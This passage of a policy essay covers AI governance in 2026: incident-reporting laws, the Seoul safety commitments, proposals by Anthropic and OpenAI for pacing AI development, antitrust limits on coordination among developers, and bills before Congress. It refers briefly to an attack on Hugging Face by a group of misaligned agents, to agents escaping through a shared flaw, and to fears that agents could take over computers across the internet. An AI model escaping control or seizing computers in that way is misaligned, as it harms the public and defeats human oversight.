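When a developer describes its own failure in detail, others can use that description to sue it, investigate it or copy its technology. California's attorney general announced an investigation after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which state law arguably didn't require it to disclose. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that say less.

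A legal duty to report reduces that disadvantage because competitors have to report too. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest large developer, with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine is at most 0.2% of revenue. A company that expected a report to bring an expensive lawsuit might prefer to risk the fine, so the law also has to make reporting legally safer.

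California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests and plan to publish only anonymised totals. New York's law gives private parties no right to sue over violations. It also leaves a large developer free to argue that someone else caused the harm, which Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, see as an effort to ease concerns about liability. But neither provision stops a customer from suing under other laws, and New York's text does not bar a court from using an incident report as evidence.

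CIRCIA goes further by barring courts from admitting reports made under it as evidence and preventing anyone from suing a company merely for filing one. It also protects papers written solely to prepare a report, but not the company's ordinary records. In the retailer's case, a similar rule would stop customers from using the developer's report to the government in court, but they could still demand the agent's activity logs. This seems a reasonable compromise, since reporting would leave the developer no worse off and customers would keep the evidence they would have had anyway.

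Protecting trade secrets depends on controlling who reads each part of a report, which is easier if the form has separate fields instead of a single block of text. The authority could see everything, other developers could receive a description of the fault once a fix was available, and the public could see the number of incidents by type of harm. Removing the developer's name would not always conceal its identity, since only a few companies train the largest models and a distinctive incident might point to one of them. The description shared with other developers should therefore leave out technical details they don't need.

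Too much secrecy would keep a report from helping another developer whose agents could escape through the same flaw. Arnold and Llerena recommend that governments share such information with officials, allies and vulnerable companies, and point out that outside experts were among the first to ask useful questions about the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 permits the state to pass reports to legislators and the federal government, but the state must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The law sets no deadline for anyone to warn other developers.

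Developers also object that broad reporting rules would overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) count how incident information is sorted among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The factual fields would help, because software could use them to put a report of continuing harm ahead of one about an agent that crossed a boundary and did nothing. Less urgent events could go into a quarterly summary, like the periodic reports Arnold and Llerena suggest. Arnold and Llerena also warn that if a reporting duty applies only when a developer carries out a risk assessment, and no law specifies how thorough the assessment must be, the developer can avoid reporting by not looking very hard.

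## Can competing AI developers agree on a date without a law?

AI developers have already agreed on one safety deadline without a law. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to explain what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later.

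### What the Seoul deadline achieved

In March 2025, METR, the research group that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, counted 12 published frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had all published theirs in the last days before the summit, which suggests the date made a difference. xAI produced only a draft, which covered models it had not begun to develop. It promised a final version within three months and took six. The other eight signatories, including IBM, Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu, had published nothing that METR counted.

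The frameworks also varied in quality. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 52%. The benchmark is demanding, so a low score doesn't show that a company broke its promise. But most of the companies had not specified how capable a model would have to become before they paused development, and without that threshold, nobody can tell when the promise to stop applies.

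Nobody had the job of ruling on breaches either. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and the dispute ended there.

Earlier promises that companies made to the White House from July 2023 had no common deadline. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a rubric to score 16 companies on the eight commitments, based on public evidence. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was slightly above half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The study measures disclosure as much as behaviour, because a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose it would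 also have scored zero.

The Seoul deadline worked about as well as one could expect for a task that requires little sacrifice. A company that publishes a framework loses almost nothing if its rivals don't, but it could lose a great deal if it stopped training a model and they carried on.

### Why one company's restraint depends on its rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3, published in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do regardless of other developers from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the strictest measures into the second group. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

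Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, worried that without fixed thresholds danger could build up gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm. A simpler objection is that a promise to stop is most useful when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, and Anthropic weakened its promise as competition grew more intense. But a promise a company would not have kept gives everyone else false confidence.

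Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem as a prisoner's dilemma, and the ten-firm public-good game is a larger version of it. Suppose one developer is 60 days ahead of its closest rival. If both delay their work by 90 days, the leader keeps its 60-day lead, but if only the leader delays, it falls 30 days behind. If the leader alone delayed by 14 days, it would still be 46 days ahead.

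Anthropic's choices fit this arithmetic. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The law that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes would require 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A company can afford the short wait alone, but it would take a considerable risk with the long one. (The arithmetic exaggerates the cost, because a company could still sell the model and do other research during the wait.)

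Still, competing companies have slowed down without an agreement. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay, although one morning's price is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. But each company chose the timing and length of its own pause, and could end it whenever it liked.

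### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in SmarterX). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The tools were for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the statement in similar terms, saying it believed the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

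By September, Amodei thought that point had arrived. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over computers across the internet. The essay proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. The evaluators come first because the other two steps depend on being able to check what companies are doing.

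Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord on "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord creates no binding rules, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn it into regulation.

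In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five elements for a law. The first three are risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The fourth is the waiting period, meant to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and the fifth is a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could block both the release of a model and its use inside the company. Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

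OpenAI's proposal starts with a way to compare developers' models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing between two equally likely words or word fragments. The Rupture Brief reports the logarithm of this number, called the *loss*, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A small drop in perplexity can therefore accompany a very large increase in what models can do.

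On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on a series of limits on AI capability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need adequate safeguards before each step up in capability. The proposal resembles Thaler's recommendation of measurable criteria for internet protocols, except that the criterion for moving on is safety instead of adoption.

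Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and praised OpenAI for sharing its data, but found three problems with using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what models learn in later training, companies can manipulate it, and capping it would push them towards more *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by getting rewards for good results. In an example the Rupture Brief takes from Kaplan's data, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, so a limit based only on loss would have treated them as equals.

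The two companies' figures aren't comparable either, because each tests its models on its own private code. An outside evaluator could fix that by keeping one secret collection of text and testing every company's models on it. The evaluator would have to calculate the loss per character, since different models divide text into different fragments. This measure would not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, so a limit would also need tests of what the finished model can do.

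| Proposal | What companies would do | What would trigger it | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Nothing yet; governments would support work on tools for slowing down | Not specified | Not specified |
| White House accord, September | Adopt controls, audits and board oversight | Signing the accord | Internal and outside auditors, and boards |
| Amodei's waiting period, November | Wait before using a new model to improve later ones | Training a much more capable model | Embedded evaluators and government |
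| OpenAI's limits, November | Stay below a limit until safeguards are good enough | Reaching an agreed level of capability | No outside body named |

None of these proposals requires all companies to make the change on the same day. Under Amodei's waiting period, each company would start its own clock when it finished training a model. OpenAI's limits would apply to each company when its models reached them, and companies might reach them months apart. Compliance would therefore be harder to verify than the move to next-day settlement, where everyone could see on 28 May whether the change had happened.

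Getting companies to agree on the details may be even harder. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had explained to employees three proposals the industry had discussed. The article predicted that OpenAI would get a "reality check" on how difficult pacing is.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves instead of the public, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Karpf (2026) raises a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioning whether the industry should police itself at all and noting that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

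The charge of self-interest is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. If a law limits how fast everyone's capabilities can grow, the leading company may stay ahead. Testing requirements also cost a small developer a larger share of its revenue. But a waiting period that applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities would fall most often on the leader, which trains most of those models. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new rules, and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably have asked for the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on liability and state law but calls even the safety practices Anthropic holds up as a model "woefully inadequate".

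### What rivals may lawfully agree

AI developers might break the law by agreeing to slow down, even if they all wanted to. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. They usually apply this more lenient test to technical standards because standards help products work together. A 2004 law confirms that the test applies to standards bodies and lets those that notify the government avoid triple damages, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part.

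The process has to be fair, however. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, filled a standards meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that they were not immune from antitrust liability. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines similarly favour voluntary standards that anyone can help write through a transparent procedure and that are accessible on fair terms.

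Two cases against carmakers show how an agreement on timing can go wrong. In 1969, the US government accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, partly by agreeing on when to install it. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it revealed the arrangement. A common date for adopting a safety measure should therefore be a deadline, with every company free to adopt the measure earlier.

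With that condition, platforms could probably use an open standards body to agree on a date to start preserving provenance records. An agreement among shops and banks to refuse unidentified AI agents would be riskier, because it would exclude some developers from the market. In 1961, the Supreme Court allowed a maker of gas burners to sue a trade association and gas companies that had refused to supply gas for burners the association had not approved. Shops and banks would need objective criteria that any developer could meet, and each should decide for itself whom to refuse.

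A joint limit on releases or capabilities is even riskier, since it restricts the product the companies compete to sell. The developers would argue that they were protecting the public, but the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. A professional society of American engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that this argument amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. AI developers could try to distinguish their case by showing that a limit made their products better or more trustworthy, but they could not be confident of winning.

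Pachocki's version might avoid some of this danger. According to Kaplan, Pachocki suggested that each company could use the measure and adopt common limits on its own. Competition law generally allows a company to copy a rival's public policy if it makes the decision alone. But the company could also drop the policy on its own, and if executives exchange assurances to prevent that, a court might find that they had made an agreement.

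In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) consider using a shared auditor. If one company's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, the auditor would tell the others, and all of them would pause related work until they had suitable safeguards. The auditor could keep each company's technical secrets from the rest. But an agreement made through an intermediary is still an agreement under antitrust law, so the auditor would help more with verification than with legal risk.

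Companies have several ways to reduce the legal risk:

| Route | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Let developers share information about threats and work out common safety practices | Give its members immunity |
| Government review letter | Tell companies whether an authority intends to challenge a specific plan | Bind courts or stop private lawsuits |
| Statutory exemption | Protect an agreement in court if the companies keep to its terms | Make companies join, unless the law also requires it |

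Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, its members announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum would be a natural place to write test methods or a playbook, but a poor one for negotiating release dates, because its members are competitors.

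An antitrust exemption may not need a new law. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies to meet threats to national defence, and it gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not work. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. But the act is meant mainly to increase production, so applying it to a slowdown would stretch its purpose. Congress could provide more certainty by writing a narrow exemption for AI safety.

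The authorities' recent general guidance offers limited help. In December 2024, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked the public what new guidance should cover. The European Commission has been more willing to assess individual plans. In July 2025, it informally approved a plan by port operators to buy electric equipment together and set common specifications for it. AI developers could ask for similar guidance on a shared test or a deadline for adoption, though a joint limit on capabilities would be a much larger request.

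### Private standards or a law

The strongest argument for doing without a law comes from comparing private standards with regulation as it actually works. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that private standards are a "second-best" solution because the best one is unattainable. An ideal system would be expert, democratic, quick to adapt and cheap to enforce, but these aims conflict. Democratic procedures take time, for example, and the people with the most expertise often have a financial interest in the result. Mueller and Yoo therefore reject the common practice of comparing real standards with idealized regulation.

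The four advantages claimed for standards are decentralised experiments, the expertise of people close to the technology, speed, and reach across borders. However, the EU's rules for high-risk AI were delayed mainly because the standards were late, which shows that both law and private experts can be slow.

Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that standards don't bind anyone and that industry can capture the bodies that write them, but they believe good institutional design and government support can manage these problems. That is plausible for agent identity, where a developer that follows the standard gets its agents into more shops. Their main precedents, such as internet protocols and wireless networks, offered the same kind of reward. With a limit on capabilities, however, companies that comply may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei concludes that voluntary action can't be a complete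 solution, since "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Pacing needs everyone to take part, as in the weakest-link game, but it also gives each company a reason to stay out.

The two approaches can also work together, as the EU's voluntary labelling code and the legal duty behind it do. Similarly, a law on AI development could require companies to pass independent tests and let a standards body set the details.

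Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals that members of the US Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest towards pacing AI development. It would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

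None of the three is law, and a bill may struggle to become law even after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto AI regulation and that supporters would need enough Republican votes to override a veto. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer.

### Whether 18 months is too long

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, slightly longer than the 15 months American securities firms had to prepare for next-day settlement. But AI developers and their regulators would be preparing for models that nobody had built when Congress wrote the law, whereas the securities firms knew what a share trade would look like by their deadline.

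If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, most of its measures would begin on 1 September 2028, about a year after the end of the period in which Amodei feared a group of agents might be able to take over the internet. His forecast may be wrong, but legislators who want to prevent that kind of event have to take such forecasts seriously. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier essay by Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

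A shorter lead time has its own risks. A new regulator has to hire people who can test advanced models, and Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for blocking a model so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. If the regulator isn't ready, it may approve everything or delay harmless models for months. Companies would also have good reason to expect a postponement, as banks did before Swift's address deadline.

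Some duties take less preparation than others, though. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators and had begun working with them by November. A law could therefore give large developers about three months to start admitting evaluators and reporting serious incidents. The waiting period could start almost as soon, because a company needs no new technology to hold off on using a model, and the evaluators could check that it complied.

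Limits on capability growth would take longer, since Kaplan and Pachocki have not yet settled how to measure it. Congress could set a deadline for the regulator to choose a measure, and a simpler temporary rule that would apply if the regulator missed the deadline. The regulator would also need the power to revise the measure without a new law, because a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones in 2027 may be useless by the time the limits begin.
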